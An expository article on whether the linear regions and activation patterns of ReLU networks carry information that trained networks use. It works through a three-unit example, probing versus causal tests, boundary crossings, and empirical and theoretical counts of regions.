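# Do the linear regions of ReLU networks carry information the network uses?

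## Linear regions, activation patterns and the question of use

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes a continuous function made of flat pieces. Each piece covers a part of the input space called a linear region, which is a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. Within a linear region, the network's output is the input multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus a fixed vector.

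Mathematicians have counted linear regions for more than a decade, mainly to measure how complicated a function a network of a given size can express. In interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, the question is whether the region an input falls in carries information that the later layers and the output depend on. The division into regions might instead be mostly a by-product, since any approximation of a curved function by flat pieces must have edges somewhere.

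Opinions differ widely on whether networks use the information in their linear regions. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) treats a network as a set of paths from input to output, some of which are active for each input, and concludes from experiments that the record of active paths holds almost all the information in a trained network. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues propose groups of neighbouring regions as the basic unit for describing what a network has learned, but say they are not sure the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

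### Gates, patterns and regions

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation, usually written z. The unit then outputs its activation, max(0, z), which becomes part of the input to the next layer. A layer's weights form a matrix W, its biases a vector b and its activations a vector h.

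The same step can also take the form of a product:

ReLU(z) = z × g, where g = 1 if z > 0 and g = 0 otherwise.

The factor g is the unit's gate. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) pointed out in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* that the same weight vector determines both whether the unit is on and how large its output is when it is on. They saw no strong theoretical reason to use one vector for both.

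The double role matters for training because gradient descent, the usual training method, gets no direct signal about where a gate should switch. It changes weights by following derivatives of the error, and a gate is a step function, whose derivative is zero wherever it is defined. Training moves the gates only because they share their weights with the values. This is some reason to suspect that the gates' settings are a by-product of learning the values. It is not a strong one, because Fiat and colleagues grant that on some problems the sharing steers training towards better solutions.

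The activation pattern of an input is the list of all the network's gates for that input (some papers call it a spline code, a submask or a neural code). A region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern, and the partition is the division of the space into regions. Every input has exactly one pattern, so the regions do not overlap and together they fill the space (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025, *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*). The boundary of a unit is the set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero, so its gate switches there. Papers differ in how they treat inputs on the boundary. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives each unit a sign of 1, 0 or −1 and reserves 0 for these inputs.

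Once the pattern is fixed, nothing nonlinear remains. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a layer's gates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then h = Dz for that layer, and Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, chained these equations from one layer to the next. For a network with two hidden layers, meaning layers between input and output, and a plain linear output, the chain gives

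y = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + c, with c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

This is an affine map, meaning multiplication by a matrix plus a constant vector. A deeper network only makes the product longer. The weight matrices are the same in every region, and only the zeros and ones in D₁ and D₂ vary. A zero on the diagonal removes one unit's contribution, including its bias. If all the gates of some layer are zero, the product is zero and the output is constant throughout the region.

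The formula also explains why each region is a convex polytope (possibly unbounded), that is, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Each first-layer gate imposes one such inequality on the input. With those gates fixed, the second layer's pre-activations are affine functions of the input, so each second-layer gate adds another inequality, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

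### A network of three units

Take a network with two inputs, two units in its first layer and one unit after them:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5)

Three gates allow eight patterns on paper, but only six of them occur. In the order h₁, h₂, y they are:

| Pattern | Inputs that produce it | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1) | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0.5 |
| (1,0,1) | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 |
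| (0,1,1) | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and 0 < x₁ − x₂ < 0.25 | −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5 |
| (0,1,0) | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.25 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ and 3x₂ > x₁ + 0.5 | −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5 |
| (1,1,0) | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ and 3x₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.5 | 0 |

The missing patterns are (0,0,0) and (1,0,0). When h₂ is off, the last pre-activation equals h₁ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5, so the last gate must be 1. Larger networks exclude patterns for similar reasons. In an illustrated account of such networks, the trading firm Jane Street gives the example of eight first-layer units on a two-dimensional input, where at most 37 of the 256 conceivable patterns occur. Sudjianto and colleagues found 22 regions in a network with two units in the first layer and four in the second, which has 64 conceivable patterns.

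The output column follows from the matrix product and is easiest to check path by path. With all three gates open, x₁ reaches y through h₁ with weight 1 × 1 and through h₂ with weight 1 × (−2), for a total of −1. Input x₂ reaches y through h₁ with weight 1 × 1 and through h₂ with weight (−1) × (−2), for a total of 3. These totals are the coefficients in the row for (1,1,1). Closing the gate of h₁ removes one path from each sum and leaves −2 and 2, the coefficients for (0,1,1).

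The boundaries of h₁ and h₂ are the straight lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂, but the boundary of the last unit bends. Where only h₂ is on, the last unit's pre-activation is 0.5 − 2(x₁ − x₂), which is zero along x₂ = x₁ − 0.25, a line of slope 1. Where h₁ is also on, the pre-activation is zero along x₂ = (x₁ + 0.5)/3, a line of slope one third. The two segments meet at (0.625, 0.375), which is on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The boundary bends there because h₁ switches on at that line, so the last unit receives a different affine function of the input on each side.

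Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that, for all but a negligible set of weights, the boundary of a unit in a later layer coincides with a single hyperplane inside each region of the layers before it, and can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier unit. In an example from Gaines and Bi, the lines of three first-layer units cut the plane into seven regions, and the boundary of a single second-layer unit runs through six of them, bending at each crossing, until it closes into a ring. Other such boundaries have several disconnected parts.

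The two bottom-right regions of the example, (0,1,0) and (1,1,0), both give y = 0. When an input moves from (0.5, 0) to (2, 0), the gate of h₁ switches from 0 to 1, but the output does not change because the last unit is off on both sides. Hanin and Rolnick call a set of inputs with one pattern an activation region, and use "linear region" for a connected piece of input space on which the slope of the network's function never jumps. By these definitions, the example has six activation regions and five linear regions. In general, a linear region may join several activation regions, and then it need not be convex. However, they showed that for typical weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions, and much of the literature treats the terms as interchangeable. Below, "region" means a set of inputs with one activation pattern.

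The same construction can start from the activations at any layer instead of the network's input. Black and colleagues divide the space of those activations using the gates of the later layers. Activations with the same pattern then go through the same affine map in the rest of the network. In the example, the activation space of the first layer has coordinates h₁ and h₂, and the only later gate belongs to y. The boundary of that gate is the straight line h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5 = 0 in this space, and it bends in the input space only because of the first layer.

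Even this minimal partition shows why Black and colleagues wanted something besides directions. A direction is a vector in a layer's activation space, and many researchers take each direction to stand for one feature, with the activation's length along it as the feature's strength. Suppose h₁ is zero and h₂ grows. The activation keeps pointing the same way, but the output falls steadily until h₂ reaches 0.25 and then stays at zero. The partition's boundary marks this threshold, which the direction alone does not reveal.

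### Why the gates pose a puzzle

The output of a ReLU network depends, in one sense, on its activation pattern by definition, because the formula for the affine map contains the gates. This is also true of an untrained network with random weights, so it cannot be evidence that training has put anything useful into the pattern.

Each layer also passes only its activations to the next, not its activation pattern. The last unit of the example receives two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and no separate signal about which gates are open. It could respond to a gate only through the number the gate lets through, which is close to zero just after the gate opens. An activation of 0.001 has nearly the same effect on this unit as an activation of 0, although the patterns differ.

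*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) formalizes the relation between the region label and the activations at a layer. Both are functions of the input, and in general neither determines the other, because activations vary within a region and inputs from different regions can produce the same activations. At the first layer, however, the activations do determine the region, since a positive activation means an open gate and a zero means a closed one. At deeper layers, the activations may not determine which earlier gates were open. In the example network, the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0.8) have the patterns (1,0,1) and (1,1,1) but both give y = 0.9, so a further layer that received only y could not distinguish them.

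An outside observer, however, can record every gate, and so can have more information than the network passes on. Suppose we label each input to the example by which side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 it lies on. The gate of h₁ gives that label without error, but the label makes no difference to what the network does anywhere in the area where y = 0.

### Three claims about the pattern

Discussions of linear regions often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that information, such as the class of an image or the topic of a text, can be decoded from the activation pattern. The second is that the network depends on that information, so its output would change accordingly if the pattern carried different information. The third is that regions explain the network better than other units of description, such as single neurons or directions.

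Decoding uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's internal state. Success on inputs outside the probe's training set shows that the property is recoverable, but not how much of that success is due to the state and how much to the probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a baseline for this, a control task that assigns each word a random label, which the probe can only memorise. On part-of-speech tagging, a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3 percent accuracy and a linear probe 97.2 percent. On the random labels, the hidden-layer probe reached 92.8 percent and the linear probe 71.2 percent. Most of the hidden-layer probe's success on tagging could therefore have come from its own capacity. Probes of activation patterns have the same problem, since a long list of gates often identifies an input almost uniquely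 and a strong probe can use it as a lookup key. They also need a second baseline, the patterns of an untrained network, because any partition of the input space, even a random one, reveals something about where an input lies.

Even a well-controlled probe cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports tests on synthetic data in which probes recovered a property with high accuracy although the network's task did not require it. A network can also use information that probes decode poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to count the objects in simple pictures. They then copied the internal state of single patches from one picture's run into another's. In the middle layers, copying the state of an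 object patch from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the count from 1 to 2, although the patch contained the same object in both pictures and probes could decode the total count from such patches only poorly. In the last layers, the probes exceeded 90 percent accuracy on the object patches, but copying those patches had no effect. The study covers one small model and 20 pairs of artificial images, which is enough to show that decodability and causal effect can differ, but not how often they do.

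Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version of the gap in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke a probe for truthfulness into many component features and removed some of those features from the model's activations. Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's sensitivity flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many features they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference shrank to about 12 percent versus 8.5 percent, so the features that ranked high only for the probe also had some effect on the model's answers.

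Showing that a network depends on a component requires an intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists the standard kinds. A necessity test replaces the component's activations with neutral values and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. A sufficiency test does this to everything except the component and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Both need a comparison with random components of the same size. An interchange test swaps the component's state between two inputs that call for different behaviour and checks whether the output changes to match.

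Gates are hard to study with these tests because closing a gate also removes the activation's value. At the input (1, 0.8), the example network has h₁ = 0.8, h₂ = 0.2 and y = 0.9. Forcing the gate of h₁ shut lowers y to 0.1, but anyone who believes that only activations matter would predict the same drop, since the value 0.8 is gone. Separating the two effects requires holding the pre-activations fixed and exchanging only the gates. Applying the first-layer gates from (0.6, 0.8), where h₂ is off, to the pre-activations of (1, 0.8) gives y = 1.3, although each input on its own gives 0.9. This difference is due to the gates alone, but the exchange puts the network in a state it never enters by itself, with a positive pre-activation behind a closed gate. A large enough departure of this kind could disrupt any network, trained or not. A convincing test would therefore show that the output moves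 towards the class the gates came from, and that it does so much more than in an untrained network or with randomly chosen gates.

Even a clear result of that kind would leave open whether regions are the right thing to describe. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units researchers have used in causal analysis: whole layers, single neurons, attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text), and directions or larger subspaces. Mueller and colleagues judge a unit by its granularity, by whether all the relevant influence passes through it, and by whether it is part of the network or needs an extra model to find it. They also call for units that go beyond the mostly linear ones in current use. Regions are a natural candidate because they are nonlinear and can be read directly from the gates. Mueller and colleagues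 add that there is no common standard for comparing kinds of unit, and Barez and colleagues similarly object that baselines are missing. The protocol Barez and colleagues propose would compare a new method with random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), individual neurons and, where labels exist, supervised probes.

The exactness of regions does not settle such a comparison in their favour. The full set of regions with their affine maps reproduces a ReLU network's output perfectly, but so does the list of its weights, and a realistic network has far more regions than there are data points anyone could examine. Black and colleagues point out that the polytope view and the direction view are identical within one region, so they differ only where activations cross boundaries. If the crossings that ordinary data produce change little, a modest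 set of directions will predict the network's behaviour about as well as the regions do, and will be a much simpler description. Regions have the advantage if many features, like h₂ in the example, have thresholds past which their effect changes, and if a manageable number of regions captures those thresholds.

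## What changes when an input crosses a boundary

When an input crosses a boundary, one gate switches and the network applies a different affine map. Suppose the gate of unit k opens and all the others stay the same. The gates of the earlier layers are fixed, so the unit's pre-activation is an affine function of the input, z(x) = p·x + q. The effect of the unit on the output is its downstream weight, u. For a single output, u is the sum, over all paths from the unit to that output that run only through open gates, of the product of the weights along each path. If the network has several outputs, u is a vector with one such sum for each.

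With its gate closed, the unit contributes nothing to the output. With its gate open, it contributes u times z(x). The two affine maps therefore differ by

f_open(x) − f_closed(x) = u z(x) = u(p·x + q).

The matrices of the two maps differ by upᵀ, which contains every product of an entry of u and an entry of p. Each row of upᵀ is a multiple of p, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is one unless u or p is zero, in which case the two matrices are equal.

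On the boundary z is zero, so the two maps give the same output. At a distance d from the boundary, their outputs differ by ‖u‖‖p‖d. The output is therefore continuous across a single boundary, but its slope jumps because the matrix changes by upᵀ. This rank-one change can be large, so neighbouring regions have similar maps only if upᵀ is small compared with the matrix it is added to.

In the three-unit network of the previous section, the map for pattern (0,1,1) is −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5 and the map for (1,1,1) is −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5. Their difference is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the pre-activation of h₁ times a downstream weight of 1. At (0.555, 0.455), just past the boundary, the old map would give 0.3 and the new one gives 0.31. At (1.05, 0.95), farther from the boundary, the values are 0.3 and 1.3.

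The last unit is off in both (0,1,0) and (1,1,0), so the downstream weight of h₁ is zero and switching h₁ on or off has no effect. In a network with more than one hidden layer, a gate's effect therefore depends on which other gates are open.

### Adding up many crossings

Two images usually have many boundaries between them. Along the straight path from an input a to an input b, each crossing changes the slope of the output, and the changes accumulate:

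f(b) = f(a) + M(b − a) + Σᵢ (1 − tᵢ) |pᵢ·(b − a)| uᵢ.

Here M is the matrix of the region that contains a, and tᵢ is the fraction of the path covered at crossing i. The absolute value appears because opening a gate starts a growing contribution and closing one ends a shrinking contribution, and both change the output's slope in the same direction.

In the example, moving from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0.8) would raise the output from 0.9 to 1.3 if the first region's map applied all the way. But the gate of h₂ opens halfway along, and by the formula this crossing adds ½ × 0.4 × (−2) = −0.4, which brings the output back to 0.9. The exchange of gates in the previous section also produced 1.3, because it kept the first region's map past the boundary.

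The Hamming distance between two activation patterns, the number of gates in which they differ, is a poor guide to how much the network's computation differs between two inputs. A crossing matters more if it comes early on the path, if the pre-activation changes steeply and if the downstream weight is large, and bends in opposite directions cancel. But without any crossings the network would be a single affine map, so the small effect of one switch near its boundary doesn't show that the whole pattern is unimportant.

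### What a pattern fixes without the weights

Another way to ask what a pattern contributes is to fix it and let the weights vary, as Alexandr and Montúfar did in 2025 with what they call pattern varieties. For a chosen set of patterns, they look for polynomial equations that the matrices a network produces satisfy for all values of its weights.

A single pattern constrains the matrix of its affine map only by limiting its rank, which cannot exceed the number of open gates in the hidden layer with the fewest. With two inputs, two outputs and one open gate between them, the entries must satisfy m₁₁m₂₂ = m₁₂m₂₁, so without biases every output lies on one line. In a large classifier this limit usually has no effect. With ten classes, for example, the matrix has ten rows and so a rank of at most ten, and the pattern adds no further limit if every hidden layer has at least ten open gates.

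An activation pattern does not determine the predicted class. Swapping the final-layer weights of two classes swaps those classes in every prediction without changing any hidden gate. Someone can infer a class from a pattern only if they know the weights or have learned from examples which patterns go with which class.

The matrices a ReLU network applies under two activation patterns are constrained jointly as well as separately. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, let *a* units be open only in the first pattern, *b* only in the second and *c* in both. The first matrix then has rank at most *a* + *c*, the second at most *b* + *c*, and their difference at most *a* + *b*, which is the Hamming distance between the patterns. Placing the two matrices side by side or one above the other gives a larger matrix of rank at most *a* + *b* + *c*. Alexandr and Montúfar conjectured that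 every other equation the two matrices must satisfy follows from these rank bounds, and *Defining equations for two-block shallow ReLU pattern varieties* (Alexandr, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proved it. For four inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and the patterns (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), the two matrices have 32 entries in total but only 21 degrees of freedom.

Deeper networks are harder to describe this way, but the rank-one rule for a single gate still holds. Alexandr and Montúfar give an example with hidden layers of three, two and three units, in which switching one first-layer gate closes six paths through the network. The matrices on the two sides of the boundary still differ by a rank-one matrix, because all six paths run through the same unit.

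The constraints tighten as the number of regions grows. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, studied the complete set of regions of networks with one hidden layer and no biases. In such a network, crossing a given unit's boundary changes the matrix by the same amount wherever the crossing happens. In their example, which has two inputs, three hidden units and one output, the six regions have 12 coefficients in total, of which six are free. Their general formula gives 30 free coefficients for a network with three inputs, ten hidden units and one output. If no three of the ten boundaries share a line, that network has 92 regions with 276 coefficients in total.

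The maps of different regions are thus far from independent. Measuring them on both sides of every boundary would reveal the product of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Finkel and colleagues also consider units whose outgoing weights are all zero. Such a unit still divides the input space, but its boundary can move without changing the function, so the partition includes distinctions that don't affect the output.

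These equations hold for any weights, including weights under which the chosen patterns never occur. They describe how a pattern constrains the output but leave out the inequalities that determine where in the input space the pattern occurs, if it occurs at all. That location is what a trained network could have adapted to its data.

### Where region counts and nonlinearity part company

Researchers have often used the number of regions to measure how nonlinear a network is. The formula for many crossings gives a reason to doubt this measure, since a crossing adds the same amount to the count whether the slope changes a little or a lot. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested the measure on two kinds of convolutional image classifier, VGG8 and ResNet18. ResNet18 also has shortcut connections between layers. They trained both kinds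 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and also trained VGG8 on the 100-class version.

Earlier numerical methods sampled evenly spaced points on a line and counted the distinct activation patterns, which misses any region that fits between two samples. Each pre-activation is affine along the line until some gate switches, so Gamba and colleagues' program can calculate where each one reaches zero. It steps past the nearest such point, updates the gates and repeats. It finds every region longer than 10⁻⁶ along the line. About 2 percent of the regions it found were at or below that length. The count is exact to this resolution only along lines, not across the whole input space.

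The lines came from 1,024 training images. For each image, the researchers made eight copies shifted around a small circle and joined them into a closed path, so that the measurements stayed close to real data.

Their alternative to the count is absolute deviation. On each straight segment, this is the area between the network's output and the straight line joining the output's two end values, so it depends on the length of each region and on the slope and constant of its map. In the three-unit network, the paths from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0.8) and from (0.5, 0) to (2, 0) each have one crossing, but their absolute deviations differ. On the first path, the output rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and falls back to 0.9, which gives a deviation of 0.04. On the second, the output is zero throughout, so the deviation is also zero.

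Gamba and colleagues trained networks that should differ in nonlinearity. They corrupted some of the training labels and trained until the network fitted all of them, which requires a more contorted function. They also trained networks with and without data augmentation, because training on altered copies of the images tends to make the function smoother. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 paths on which the first network in each pair scored higher, averaged over three training runs.

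| Networks compared | VGG8: deviation | VGG8: region count | ResNet18: deviation | ResNet18: region count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation, with augmentation | 98% | 66% | 100% | 3% |
| 20% corrupted labels, clean labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| All labels corrupted, clean labels | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained without augmentation, untrained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

Both measures rise with training. With corrupted labels, they agree for ResNet18 but contradict each other for VGG8, where the network trained on clean labels had more regions on nearly every path. The 66 percent figure for augmentation varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

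Gamba and colleagues also compared paths within one network. Across all settings, the rank correlation between count and deviation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 would mean that both order the paths identically and 0 that they are unrelated.

In a further experiment, they trained ResNet18s of increasing width with 20 percent of the labels corrupted. Test error first fell, then rose to a peak at the width where the network could just fit every training label, then fell again. Absolute deviation also peaked at that width and then declined, while the region count kept growing. Past that width, neighbouring regions had more similar maps, which is one reason to merge such regions before trying to interpret them.

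Absolute deviation failed to separate 40 from 60 percent corrupted labels for VGG8, and 60 from 80 percent for ResNet18. By definition, it also doubles if the final layer's weights and biases double, even though the regions and predicted classes stay the same, so some of the gap between separately trained networks may reflect the scale of their outputs. This scaling does not affect the weak correlations within a single network, which are better evidence that the number of crossings is a poor measure of how much the output bends.

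### Are individual regions noise?

The LessWrong post *On polytopes* goes further, arguing that the individual regions of a trained network are "to leading order, a geometric form of noise". Its main example is a drawing program that can only draw straight lines. To approximate sin(x) between 0 and π, one can choose points at random, compute the sine at each and connect them. The lengths of the intervals between points reflect the random choice and carry almost no information about the sine function. According to the post, ReLU networks that learn such a function show similar randomness.

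The derivation supports this for a network with many units and a smooth target. The slope of the sine falls from 1 at x = 0 to −1 at x = π, so the slope changes add up to about −2 however many breakpoints there are. With 100 evenly spaced breakpoints, the largest slope change is about 0.03. Moving that breakpoint by a whole interval, also about 0.03, changes the approximation by at most about 0.001, so which of the two positions it takes has very little effect on the training loss.

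The argument is weaker when a few boundaries account for most of the function's change in slope. The function |x| is the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and shifting either unit's boundary by 0.1 produces an error of 0.1. The boundary of the last unit in the three-unit network also matters, because the output stops falling there and stays at zero. The sine example cannot settle whether a trained network has such boundaries, which is an empirical question.

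A region can have an arbitrary shape and still be informative. In the sine example, knowing which breakpoints x has passed locates x to within one interval, which gives sin(x) to within about 0.03. Decoding the output from the activation pattern is therefore compatible with the noise view, unless it works better than in an untrained network with the same number of breakpoints over the same range.

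In a reply to comments, the post's author adds that ReLUs are incidental, because other activation functions can usually implement similar functions. If so, the exact edges of regions cannot be essential to what networks learn. Switching units on and off may still be essential, since many smooth activation functions also have a range in which a unit is nearly off.

*On polytopes* does allow that averages over many regions are informative, and proposes that they track curvature, because a strongly curved function needs more and shorter linear pieces. By the standard estimate, straight-line interpolation over an interval of length ℓ has an error of about κℓ²/8, where κ is the approximate size of the second derivative. To keep this error equal everywhere, ℓ must shrink in proportion to 1/√κ, so boundary density, the number of boundaries crossed per unit of distance, must rise in proportion to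 √κ.

This holds for an approximation that uses a limited number of pieces efficiently, but a network with far more units than it needs doesn't have to be efficient. Consistent with this, Gamba and colleagues found that wider networks had more regions but computed less nonlinear functions. Still, some theoretical results support a link between boundaries and curvature. Alexandr and Montúfar cite proofs that, in very large networks whose weights barely change during training, gradient descent fits the data while minimising a curvature penalty that depends on where the boundaries were before training.

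One commenter on the post suggested recording how much the derivative changes at each boundary, as well as where the boundaries are. The author replied that density already serves as a proxy for the second derivative. The formula for many crossings supports the commenter's suggestion, because adding up the slope changes on a short stretch and dividing by its length gives exactly the network's average second derivative there. Boundary density tracks that average only if the crossings are about equally strong and bend the output the same way, so a high density of boundaries in some part of the input space doesn't by itself show that the average second derivative is large there.

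## How many regions there are and where boundaries concentrate

How much a partition can record depends first on how many regions it has. For a network with one hidden layer, the number follows from a classical result in geometry. The boundary of each unit is a hyperplane, which is a straight line if there are two inputs and a flat plane if there are three. When m hyperplanes in d dimensions have generic positions (no two are parallel, for example), they divide the space into

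R(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m hyperplanes. The sum equals 2ᵐ if m is at most d, and is close to mᵈ/d! if m is much larger than d. Thirty-two units on two inputs, for example, give 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 regions.

### The worst case and the typical case

A deeper network can have far more regions. Inside any region of the earlier layers, the next layer's boundaries are flat, so a layer of w units cuts each region into at most R(w, d) pieces. A network with L hidden layers of w units therefore has at most R(w, d)ᴸ regions, a limit that grows exponentially with depth.

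Networks that fold their input show that exponential growth is possible. Take a single input between 0 and 1 and let each layer compute

t(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2).

This function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it folds the interval in half. The next layer folds the result again, so L layers of two units each create 2ᴸ regions between 0 and 1. With d inputs, a layer of w units can fold each input into w/d pieces, so L such layers can create (w/d)ᵈᴸ regions.

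Networks with random weights come nowhere near these numbers. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, in any large enough cube of the input space, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(TN)ᵈ / d!

where N is the total number of units and is at least d. (With fewer units than inputs, the bound is 2ᴺ.) The constant T depends on how steeply the pre-activations change with the input and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth matters only through T. Over the whole input space, Hanin and Rolnick expect about Nᵈ/d! regions, as many as a single layer of N units would create. For three layers of 32 units on two inputs, that is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. Folding would produce about 16.8 million, and the upper limit is about 148 million.

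An input moving along a line enters a new region whenever some unit's pre-activation crosses zero, so one unit can add many regions only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times. Because a random bias shifts the pre-activation by an arbitrary amount, repeated crossings require either wide swings, and so steep slopes, or a bias that happens to match a set of narrow swings. The folding network has steep slopes because each layer doubles the steepness of the one before, but networks with standard random weights lack such slopes and so have fewer regions.

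The theorem doesn't guarantee that T stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions as networks trained. They trained the network of three 32-unit layers to memorise arbitrary labels for random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help. The count started near 4,608 and never exceeded a small multiple of that. In a network of the same size trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lines through the input space crossed roughly 96 regions, one per unit. Randomising some of the labels raised the number only slightly.

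### Listing regions and finding their neighbours

Even the typical number of regions in a realistic network is far too large to list, because the input dimension is the exponent. *On polytopes* gives the simplest case, a single layer of d units that each respond to a different one of d inputs. The units can be on or off in any combination, so there are 2ᵈ regions. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that is about 10²³⁶. The post raises this as an objection to an algorithm by Balestriero and LeCun whose running time is linear in the number of regions, and therefore exponential in d.

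It is possible to list every region of a small network. Gaines and Bi start from one region and use linear programming to find which units' boundaries form its sides. Switching the gate of any one of these units gives a neighbouring region, and they continue the search from there. They applied this method to networks trained to separate three clusters of points. The table gives their averages for networks with five inputs and 16 units per layer, next to values calculated from R(m, d).

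| Hidden layers | Regions found | One layer with as many units in total | Upper limit for this depth | Average neighbours per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 47 million | 9.6 |
| 3 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 9.8 |
| 4 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 9.8 |

The region counts stay close to those of a single layer with the same number of units, as Hanin and Rolnick's analysis predicts, even though these networks are trained rather than random.

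The last column illustrates a theorem by Gaines and Bi, who proved that, for all but a negligible set of weights, the average number of neighbours per region is at most 2d, whatever the network's width and depth. In the four-layer network, an average region therefore borders only about ten others, each reached by switching one of the 64 gates. In experiments that intervene on gates, switching a randomly chosen gate thus usually produces a pattern that no adjacent region has.

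They also proved that a path crossing at most (m + 1)ᴸ boundaries connects any two regions, where m is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of layers. This bound does not depend on the input dimension. For the four-layer network it is 83,521, but they estimate the true maximum at about 71. The estimate is rough, since the same method gives about 23 for a single layer of 16 units, where the correct value is 16.

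The number of crossings can exceed the Hamming distance because a path between two inputs can cross the same bent boundary more than once. For example, two units might compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and feed a third unit with pre-activation |x| − 0.5. As x moves from −1 to 1, the third unit's gate closes, the first two gates both switch, and the third gate opens again. That makes four switches, but the patterns at the two ends differ in only two gates.

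Gaines and Bi also looked at which regions contain training data, in networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and California house prices. For the two image tasks, they partitioned a small hidden layer instead of the input space. Regions with data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, the upper limit for the average over all regions. Gaines and Bi treat this as an unexplained effect of training, but region size may account for part of it. Larger regions are more likely to contain any given point and tend to have more sides. When random lines divide a plane, the average region has four sides, but the region around a fixed point has π²/2, or about 4.9, on average. A comparison with untrained networks would show how much of the effect comes from training.

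*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) shows that the boundaries between regions almost completely determine a network's weights. This is useful to an outside observer but gives the network no information.

### Two tests on an image classifier

If training adapts the partition to the task, boundaries should be denser in some places than in others. Black and colleagues predicted more boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. One reason is that a network often stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. A closed gate can keep one feature from activating another, which requires a boundary between the two.

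They tested the prediction on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. For pairs of images, they recorded the activations at one layer and the gates from that layer to the output. They then measured boundary density by dividing the Hamming distance between the two gate patterns by the straight-line distance between the two activations. The density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The p-value is so small because the sample is large (1,873 degrees of freedom), and the difference itself is small. It grows in layers closer to the output, where activations relate more to an image's class and less to its lines and textures. An untrained network didn't show this difference.

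Hamming distance probably does not explain the result. It counts each gate at most once, so it misses repeated crossings, and it should miss more of them between distant activations. If images of different classes are farther apart, this error lowers the measured density between them, which biases the measurement against the prediction.

In the second test, Black and colleagues scaled a hidden activation, keeping its direction fixed, and tracked the predicted class. They expected the class to change where boundaries were dense. As they shrank the activation, boundary density peaked about halfway to the origin. This happened in every direction they tried, including random ones, so the peak forms a kind of shell around the origin. As they enlarged the activation, the density fell, but the predicted class still changed many times. They concluded that the evidence only partly supports their prediction.

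A classifier can change its prediction without any hidden unit switching on or off, which helps explain why the class can change where the density of boundaries is low. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, and inside a region each score is an affine function of the scaling factor s. If the two highest scores in a region are 2s + 1 and 3s − 1, the prediction changes at s = 2. The border between two classes can therefore run through the interior of a region.

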